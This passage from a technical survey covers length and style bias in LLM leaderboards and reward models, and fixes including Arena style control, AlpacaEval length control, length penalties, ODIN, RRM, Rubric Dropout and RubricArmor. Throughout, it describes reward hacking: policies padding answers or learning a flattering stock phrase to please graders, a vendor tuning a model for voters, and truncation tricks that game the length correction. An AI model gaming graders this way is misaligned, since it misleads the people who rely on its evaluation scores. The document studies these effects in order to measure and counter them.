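LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, took up the problem in August 2024. In *Does style matter?*, it asked why the small GPT-4o mini did so well in the site's ranking and why Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested.

The site already used the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores, with one strength coefficient $\beta$ for each model. LMSYS added terms for form, so that the probability that model A's answer beats model B's became

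$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top Z\big).$$

The vector $Z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ contains one coefficient for each feature. The regression estimates the $\beta$s and $\gamma$ together, but the style-controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$s.

LMSYS computes each difference as a proportion, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, and then normalizes it. Before normalization, a 20-token gap gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

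| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Normalizing usually makes one unit equal to one standard deviation. If it does here, a lead of one standard deviation in length gives an answer a 56% chance of beating an equally strong rival, compared with 51% for the same lead in lists.

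The regression coefficient for lists is 0.111 when length is left out and 0.031 when it is included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes the effects of both to lists. Counts by Zhang and colleagues show that Chatbot Arena's users more often chose answers with lists and bold type, but much of that may have been a preference for the longer answers in which such formatting appears. Similarly, the coefficient of 0.249 for length may include the effect of something else that comes with length and was left out of the regression.

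| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both | Hard prompts, original and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2, 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4, 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5, 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14, 7 |

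Four of these six models shared sixth place before the correction. Afterward they were spread over 14 places, with the two small models at the bottom. LMSYS had expected this from anecdote, but matching an expectation is a weak test. Dubois and colleagues could compare their corrected scores with Chatbot Arena, whereas LMSYS had no outside ranking to check whether GPT-4o mini belonged in sixth place or eleventh.

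### Tone, and a model tuned for voters

By the spring of 2025, the operators had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic).

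| Tone | Coefficient | Win rate against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Positive | 0.015 | 59% |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 64% |

The win rates don't adjust for which models use which tone. If the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful, very positive answers would have won most of their comparisons even if voters had not cared about tone. The regression coefficients do adjust for this, and they are small next to the 0.238 for length, though the two kinds of feature may not be on quite the same scale. Very negative answers did unexpectedly well, probably because some users asked for them. Chen and colleagues mention requests such as "Roast me", which a polite answer would not satisfy.

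Emojis had a coefficient of −0.004, or practically nothing, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena's users did not favor them.

Controlling for style, tone and emojis together raised Claude 3.7 in the ranking and lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Controlling for style alone moved a preview version of Grok 3 from a tie for first place to third, according to a copy of the ranking on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

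The Llama model that Meta submitted to Chatbot Arena caused a small scandal in April 2025. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said they would add the version Meta had released to the public, and changed their rules for submissions.

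The statement does not explain how Meta customized the model, so the case isn't evidence about training with model judges in particular. It does show that a company had a version made for the kind of vote the ranking collects, and that this version appeared in the ranking. Companies also have a routine way to find out what voters like. According to the *FAQ* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), they test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and the feedback can influence which ones go forward.

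Style control can lower a model's score only for the features it measures. A model tuned directly on voters' choices may have learned other features that voters like, such as flattery or a likable way of opening an answer. The effect of those features would remain in the model's $\beta$ and be mistaken for quality.

### What the rankings correct for in 2026

Arena still uses style control, and it appears to be the default for ordinary chat, though the evidence for this is indirect. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the web search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affects votes on search answers differently. This exception would make little sense unless the other text rankings used style control by default, and the changelog lists no later change up to late October 2026.

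In 2026, Arena released the full history of its rankings, with and without style control for text, image input, search and documents. The rankings for web development and for generated images and video have only one version. The release has no rankings with sentiment control, although Chen and colleagues had said that sentiment control would soon come to every category.

Arena has also extended the method to biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favored answers on the left and answers from models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. These two corrections are much easier to defend than the one for length, because an answer's position on the screen can't make it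 better.

### Showdown and the price of waiting

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, started a rival ranking in September 2025. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company collects votes inside its own chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers to the latest message, one from the model the user has been talking to and one from another model.

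Longer answers again won more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (The two don't add up to 100% because users could also call both answers good or both bad.) Scale AI added the differences in length, number of markdown elements and loading time to its Bradley-Terry regression. Its table of ranks shows the effect of each by itself.

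| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most under length control. But a change in rank can seem bigger than it is. With all the controls in place, GPT-5 Chat was 53 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 58% of their comparisons.

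OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth place to fifth under the markdown control because it often returned plain text, while the application displayed markdown as headings and lists. The plain text made its answers harder to read in that application. Ninth place is right if that counts as a defect in the model, but fifth is right if the missing markdown was only an accident of the programming interface.

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful work, but adds that a factor missing from the regression could be responsible instead. An obvious candidate is extended thinking, which delays the answer because the model writes out its reasoning first. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped Claude on difficult prompts. If the model thinks longest on the questions where thinking helps most, the regression will attribute the benefit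 of thinking to loading time. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh when Scale AI controlled for loading time, and some of that fall may well be because the control penalized it for better answers.

### When a longer answer is better

The same objection applies to length. The regression used for length control removes everything in the score that varies with length. This includes the part that comes from real quality, $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, as well as the part of the grader's bias $B$ that length control is meant to remove.

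In an extreme case, a grader has no length bias and counts only the useful points in an answer. Each point takes about 40 words, and each extra point one answer has over the other adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. Model A makes two more points than model B on average, though the lead varies from question to question. With a two-point lead, A wins about 65% of the time because its answers are better. But length predicts the grader's choices exactly as well as the number of points does, so a regression with a linear length term and no count of points would attribute A's entire advantage to length and report a controlled win rate of 50%.

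LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality are hard to separate, and gives the example of questions that require reasoning. An answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right, so a regression on votes can't show whether voters responded to its length or its correctness.

Because each model has its own strength coefficient, a model that is both strong and wordy does not by itself make length look valuable. The length coefficient depends mostly on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual relative to its rival's. But models also tend to write more when they have more relevant content to give. A model that can supply eight relevant facts about one subject and two about another will write a longer answer about the first, so the length coefficient also includes the effect of the extra facts.

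It is hard to say how much credit for quality the corrections remove in practice. *RATE* finds that plain comparisons overstate the effect of length on reward models. If the same is true of voters and GPT-4 Turbo, the regressions overcorrect. The error should be smaller than in a plain comparison, though, because the regressions adjust for model strength.

One could also reject the aim of comparing models as if their answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues list the assumption that people would want this comparison among their method's limitations. Users get answers at whatever length the model chooses, and choosing the length is part of the job. A model that gives a one-line answer to a simple question and a full page to a difficult one has a skill that length control partly ignores, because the correction treats the models being compared as if they had written the same amount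 each time. If the rest of the regression comes out the same, the correction doesn't distinguish a model that judges length well from one whose answers are always of medium length.

### Padding that the correction misses

Length control can also remove too little, because it adjusts for the number of tokens and not for their content. If one 300-word answer is all substance and another has 200 words of substance plus an introduction and a summary, there is no length difference to correct. If the judge likes introductions and summaries, that preference counts as quality. A developer who knows that a ranking controls for length can hold length constant and still train the model to fill more of each answer with whatever the judge likes.

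The result also depends on the form of the regression. AlpacaEval's correction uses the absolute difference in length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as much as 520 against 500. Arena's divides the difference by the combined length of the two responses, so the first gap counts 17 times as much as the second. Both choices are reasonable, but neither comes from the data. Arena also uses a single length coefficient for all models in a ranking, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one per model. A single coefficient averages over people who wanted a quick fact and people who wanted an essay, and Arena's experience with search suggests that the effect of style varies with the kind of request.

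The regression can use observed comparisons to estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length if the model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If they are always longer, it has to extrapolate to a length where it has few comparisons or none, so the estimate depends on the assumption that tanh has the right shape.

### Gaming the correction

A developer can also exploit the length correction deliberately, and Dubois and colleagues tested this. They took a set of GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because every very short answer in these data loses and every answer of normal length wins, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

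To fix this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty for large values of the length coefficient $\phi_m$ when fitting the regression. If a model's failures could be due to either weakness or brevity, the regression now attributes them to weakness first. This lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The penalty also makes the regression attribute less of a wordy model's success to length. Dubois and colleagues chose a penalty weak enough to make no noticeable difference to models whose outputs had not been manipulated.

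They also compared their method with two simpler ones that users of the benchmark had proposed. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate splits the prompts into those where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter, and gives the two groups equal weight.

| Score | Points gained by truncation | Variation between concise, standard and verbose prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
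|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

An example shows why balancing fails. Suppose that only 10 of a model's 805 answers are longer than the baseline's and 9 of those win, while the other 795 are very short and all lose. The raw win rate is about 1%, but the balanced win rate is 45%, the average of 90% for the longer answers and 0% for the shorter ones.

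Nobody would submit truncated answers to a leaderboard that people read, because anyone who looked at them would notice. A milder version is harder to spot. A model might answer briefly when it is likely to lose anyway and at full length when it is likely to win. Its raw score would barely fall, and the length correction would attribute part of its weakness to brevity. Some models may do this without anyone intending to cheat, because they write little in response to questions they can't answer.

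Randomized experiments would avoid many of these problems. An operator could show voters the same answer at randomly chosen lengths and measure the effect of length from the difference in votes. Differences in models' knowledge of the subject could not distort the result. Someone would still have to shorten the answer without removing anything of value, a difficulty that the rewriting studies of graders also faced. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown. The corrections Arena has added since then are additional regression terms.

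## Do length penalties and cleaned rewards correct the training?

Controlling for length in a ranking changes a model's score but not its answers. To get shorter answers, developers have to change the reward, either by penalizing the policy for every token it writes or by trying to remove the grader's preference for length.

### A constant price on length

The simplest charge is a fixed price $\lambda$ per token:

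$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{len}(y).$$

Length penalties can limit how much answers grow. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Without a length penalty, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the answers grew rapidly, which the paper interprets as reward hacking. With a penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter. But when Singhal and colleagues used a length penalty, training failed to converge on two of their three tasks.

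The price also works in direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model. DPO relies on a property of the usual training objective. If $\pi$ is the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, its probabilities reveal the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward, then adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices. Chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.

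Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to this objective. If the penalty subtracts $\alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$ from the reward, the probability of the rater's choice becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\big[\mathrm{len}(y_c) - \mathrm{len}(y_r)\big]\right).$$

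When the chosen answer is the longer one, the last term accounts for part of the choice, so the policy learns less from the pair. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens, which makes the term 0.5 in size. Training pushes the policy toward the chosen answer in proportion to one minus the probability above. At the start, when the policy equals the reference model, this factor is 0.50 without the penalty. With the penalty, it is 0.38 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter. The pushes toward longer and shorter answers therefore cancel out if raters chose the longer answer in 62% of such pairs.

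Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means guessing how much of the raters' preference for long answers was undeserved. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, note that this extra setting complicates training.

### A price that follows the bias

Using a constant penalty per token means assuming that every extra token raises the score by the same undeserved amount. Suppose instead that a grader's bias adds 0.4 to the score as an answer grows from 100 to 300 tokens, but only 0.1 as it grows from 300 to 500, with no change in quality. The table shows how much reward remains for adding length under different penalties.

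| Price per 200 tokens | From 100 to 300 tokens | From 300 to 500 tokens | Answers drift toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 500 tokens |
| 0.05 | +0.35 | +0.05 | 500 tokens |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 300 tokens |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.35 | 100 tokens |

With a length penalty of 0.25, answers settle near 300 tokens regardless of the question. If 100 tokens would be enough, the policy adds 200 tokens of padding. If the question needs 500 tokens, the policy leaves out the last 200 unless their content adds more than 0.15 to the grader's score. No constant penalty eliminates both the padding and the omissions. To do that, the penalty would have to match the bias, at 0.4 for the first 200 extra tokens and 0.1 for the next 200.

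Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimate that shape from the reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the bias. A small network then learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Finally, the two models train in turn, eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to predict raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve, and the network refits the curve to any remaining dependence on length.

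The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B with Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They compared its reward model with an ordinary one, one with a constant length penalty, and one built by the method of *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which uses a separate output to capture the effect of length. Each reward model relabeled 8,000 preference pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on each set of new labels. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model on AlpacaEval.

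| Reward model | Qwen: raw win rate | Qwen: length-controlled | Qwen: tokens | Gemma: raw win rate | Gemma: length-controlled | Gemma: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 | 59.8% | 57.4% | 267 |
| Constant price | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 | 60.0% | 57.8% | 250 |
| ODIN | 63.2% | 58.9% | 244 | 61.2% | 58.0% | 214 |
| Fitted curve | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 | 61.6% | 59.5% | 189 |

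The fitted curve shortened answers by about 30% compared with the ordinary reward model, and the raw win rate still went up. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so that bias can't easily explain the increase. The differences between methods are less certain, because with 805 prompts each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. The fitted curve's length-controlled lead over ODIN was 3.3 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

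The curve shows the reward model's average score at each length, so it also reflects any credit longer answers deserve, not just bias. Many answers under 100 tokens may be incomplete, in which case part of the steep rise reflects quality.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is consistent with some loss of this kind. With Qwen, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when people had preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.8% after), so the correction replaced some errors with about as many new ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that the reward model only stopped using length as a shortcut, but it may also have lost some ability to recognize useful detail. They acknowledge that people often want thorough answers, so zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target.

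They did not train a policy with PPO, citing the amount of computing it needs and its sensitivity to settings. A single pass of DPO over 8,000 pairs gives a policy little chance to learn to exploit whatever bias remains, so a long reinforcement learning run would be a harder test.

### Penalties that remove needed text

The best evidence that length penalties can cut useful text comes from mathematics, where researchers can check whether the final answer is right. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) tested the crudest penalty, a hard limit on length, by training a small reasoning model with limits between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Answers that hit the limit before reaching a result earned no reward for correctness. The limits worked well on average, but performance dropped more on harder tests. An 8,192-token limit would cut off over 75% of answers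 to problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training algorithm instead. *DLER* (2025) found that tightening the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the variance of the training signal from 0.29 to 0.40. GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation, then estimated advantages poorly. With rewards normalized over the whole batch instead, training became more stable and accuracy recovered. A drop in accuracy after a length penalty therefore doesn't prove that the policy needed the missing text.

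One safeguard is to reward brevity only in correct answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same question, and adjusts the length penalty to the question's difficulty. This safeguard requires an answer key, which open-ended questions don't have.

Suppose an answer about a painkiller includes a 30-token warning for people with kidney disease. With a length penalty of 0.25 per 200 tokens, the warning lowers the reward by 0.0375. If the warning raises the grader's score by less than that, training will tend to remove it. GRPO also magnifies the difference in reward when the answers in a group are otherwise about equally good, so even a very small penalty can have a strong effect.

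A win rate would barely change if answers lost a few warnings. Zhao and colleagues measured win rates, length and general benchmark scores, which don't show whether the 30% of text that disappeared included any caveats. Moonshot AI had a similar concern about the Kimi K2 rubric, whose rules against one kind of filler might favor answers that express too little doubt.

### Keeping length out of the reward model

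ODIN tries to separate length from quality before training the policy. Its reward model has two outputs on top of the same language model. Training teaches the two outputs to predict the raters' choices together, while pushing one to correlate with length and the other not to. The policy then trains only on the second output, which is meant to measure quality.

*ODIN* compared methods by the quality they achieved at a given length, and its reward model did better than ordinary ones with both PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper also tuned the ordinary methods, including a length penalty, but found no clear rule for choosing their settings, because the best results came from adjusting several at once.

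Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared ODIN with their own method, RRM (robust reward model), which doesn't require specifying in advance which feature to remove. They reason that an answer's quality depends on the question, while superficial features such as length or bold type are present regardless of the question. In ordinary preference data, both answers address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict which one was preferred without using the prompt.

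To prevent this, they add mismatched pairs. In some, an answer to the prompt is labeled better than an answer to a different prompt, even if raters had chosen the second answer in its own pair, so a long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question becomes a losing example. In others, both answers were written for other prompts, and the pair is labeled a tie. Singhal and colleagues had used a simpler version of the first kind of pair in their augmented data.

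The method takes a fair amount of extra compute because every original pair yields 14 new ones. Most of these are too easy to teach the reward model anything, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. The dataset still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

For the main test, Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The win rates come from AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. MT-Bench is a separate test scored out of 10.

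| Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

ODIN's length-controlled win rate was almost 15 points above the ordinary reward model's, but its raw win rate was 4 points lower. If some of the text missing from ODIN's answers was useful, AlpacaEval's length correction overstates the gain. ODIN's MT-Bench score, which isn't corrected for length, suggests that the gain was mostly real. RRM's AlpacaEval result is more convincing because both win rates rose while answers became 29% shorter.

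ODIN's effect on length also varied. It shortened answers by 35% in this test, but by 4% for Qwen and 20% for Gemma in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of experiments used different preference data and different ways of choosing training pairs, so a developer can't assume that a result from one setting will hold in another.

RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%, mainly because of a 14-point gain on difficult chat questions, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that superficial features matter less in mathematics and programming, where one could reward correct answers directly.

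Their definition of a superficial feature also misses padding that is specific to the question, such as restating the user's problem or adding loosely related facts. The original pairs stay in the training data, and raters chose the longer answer in about 60% of them. A reward model could therefore learn to ignore length in answers that miss the question but still reward it in answers that address it. The mismatched pairs would never contradict that rule. The shorter answers in the table suggest that the reward model didn't fully learn it, but the method doesn't prevent it.

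Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, address the same problem with a statistical method they call causal reward modeling. They sort answers into groups by length and train the reward model both to predict raters' choices and to give the groups similar distributions of scores. The training objective penalizes differences between these distributions, measured by a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. This can detect relationships that a correlation misses. If a reward model scored medium-length answers higher than both short and long ones, length and score might have no correlation, but the groups' distributions would still differ.

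Requiring the same scores at every length is too strict if the longer answers in the data really are better. A conditional version of the method therefore compares chosen answers only with chosen answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher on average if raters chose them more often.

The researchers trained policies with PPO under many settings, then plotted each one's win rate against its answer length. The basic and conditional versions of the method both did better overall than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, but the plots don't give a single figure for the gain. Another test gave clearer numbers. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The figure was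 62.6% with the basic version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

The conditional version did badly in another test, in which models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers had selected the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as acting or music. On reviews that mentioned the topic, accuracy was 72 to 76% with an ordinary reward model, 86 to 89% with the basic version, and 56 to 61% with the conditional version, which is not far above chance. Removing a feature's influence can evidently also remove useful information, and the version that works better in one case can be worse in another.

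Wang and colleagues also point out that equal score distributions are necessary for a reward model to ignore length but don't guarantee it. Their method and ODIN both work only on features that a developer has named in advance, so a reward model cleaned of length bias can still favor headings or a confident tone.

### Dropping criteria at random

The problem with rubrics is often that a policy finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion and then receives the same credit for it at every step. Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues, removes a random 30 or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies only one criterion raises the reward only when that criterion is in use.

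With the full rubric, the gap between the training judge's scores (GPT-4o mini) and the reference judge's (Claude Sonnet 4.6) widened from 29 points to as much as 44 on medical questions. The table shows the reference judge's peak scores for Qwen3-8B, followed by the averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
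|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped out. Dropout also narrowed the gap between the judges late in training, from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine.

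Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, compared with the 57.4% that dropout averaged late in training. But finding the peak requires grading answers throughout training with the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. Dropout adds almost no cost because it changes one line of code and requires no extra calls to the judge.

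The 7-point gain in science is hard to dismiss as chance, but the smaller gains may be. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. Two runs with the same settings can differ by 3 points, which is more than the 8B model gained on medical questions.

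Yang and colleagues also analyzed what dropout does to an answer's lead, meaning how far its weighted marks exceed the group's average. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the average lead shrinks to $1-f$ of its original size, and GRPO's rescaling removes that change. What remains is noise, with a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer is above the group's average on it. Suppose one answer is 10 marks ahead because of a single criterion, while another is 10 marks ahead through ten criteria worth one mark each. With half the criteria dropped, both are 5 marks ahead on average. But the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 5 marks, and the second's only about 1.6.

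The noise makes it harder to learn a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion. It does much less against long answers that collect many small marks by mentioning many things. Such padding succeeds under rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, and a random half of such a rubric still does so. Yang and colleagues treat the analysis as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of how it works.

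Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once, so a duplicate can still reward a trick after the original criterion is dropped. The researchers' other method, Block Dropout, groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together. It raised the late reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain was in the Qwen3-4B medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher than Block Dropout in an earlier pair of runs.

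One of their sample rubrics shows how grouping could backfire. The user asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One of the rubric's 16 criteria requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". Two others require a brief answer that keeps to the age range, and they are grouped, so they drop out together. If each dropped out independently with a 50% chance, both would be absent in about a quarter of training steps. Because they are grouped, both are absent in about half, and in those steps the rest of the rubric mostly rewards adding material.

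### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe RubricArmor, a system that tries to repair a rubric before any policy can exploit it. It starts with a rubric that a language model has written for a prompt. An attacking model then writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might name Paris but place the city in Asia. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

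The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. A judge picked the better answer 70.1% of the time with the original rubrics and 77.1% with the repaired ones. The best competing method, ChasingTail, which refines rubrics by comparing good answers, reached 74.0%. The written attacks contributed to the gain, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average on one test set, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists.

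The researchers then generated rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts and trained three small Qwen models on them with GRPO. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers during training, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The two GPT models come from the same company and may share preferences, which would exaggerate the gains. Scores on HealthBench's hardest questions are somewhat more reassuring because physicians wrote the criteria and training never used them, although GPT-4.1 still applied them. On these questions, RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.0 for ChasingTail.

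The table shows how much of each method's improvement on AlpacaEval remains after controlling for length. Gains are in percentage points over the untrained model.

| Policy | Original rubrics: raw, length-controlled | ChasingTail: raw, length-controlled | RubricArmor: raw, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.3, +2.6 | +7.1, +7.2 | +8.7, +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.2, +1.3 | +12.3, +3.0 | +11.9, +4.7 |
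| Qwen3-4B | +3.1, +1.8 | +3.9, +2.0 | +5.1, +2.5 |

RubricArmor had the largest length-controlled gain for every policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that their policies improved by doing the task properly rather than by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. The 3B model's results support this, since it kept its full gain when AlpacaEval controlled for length. But the other two policies each lost at least half of their raw gain, so they probably learned to write longer answers as well as better ones, even with the repaired rubrics.

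This may be because an attack succeeds only if its answer has a defect that substantially harms the task. A correct answer with three unnecessary paragraphs would probably not count as a successful attack, so the attacks would rarely lead the system to add a criterion against padding. The system's repairs make it harder for a wrong answer to earn full marks, but a correct answer can still earn them at almost any length.
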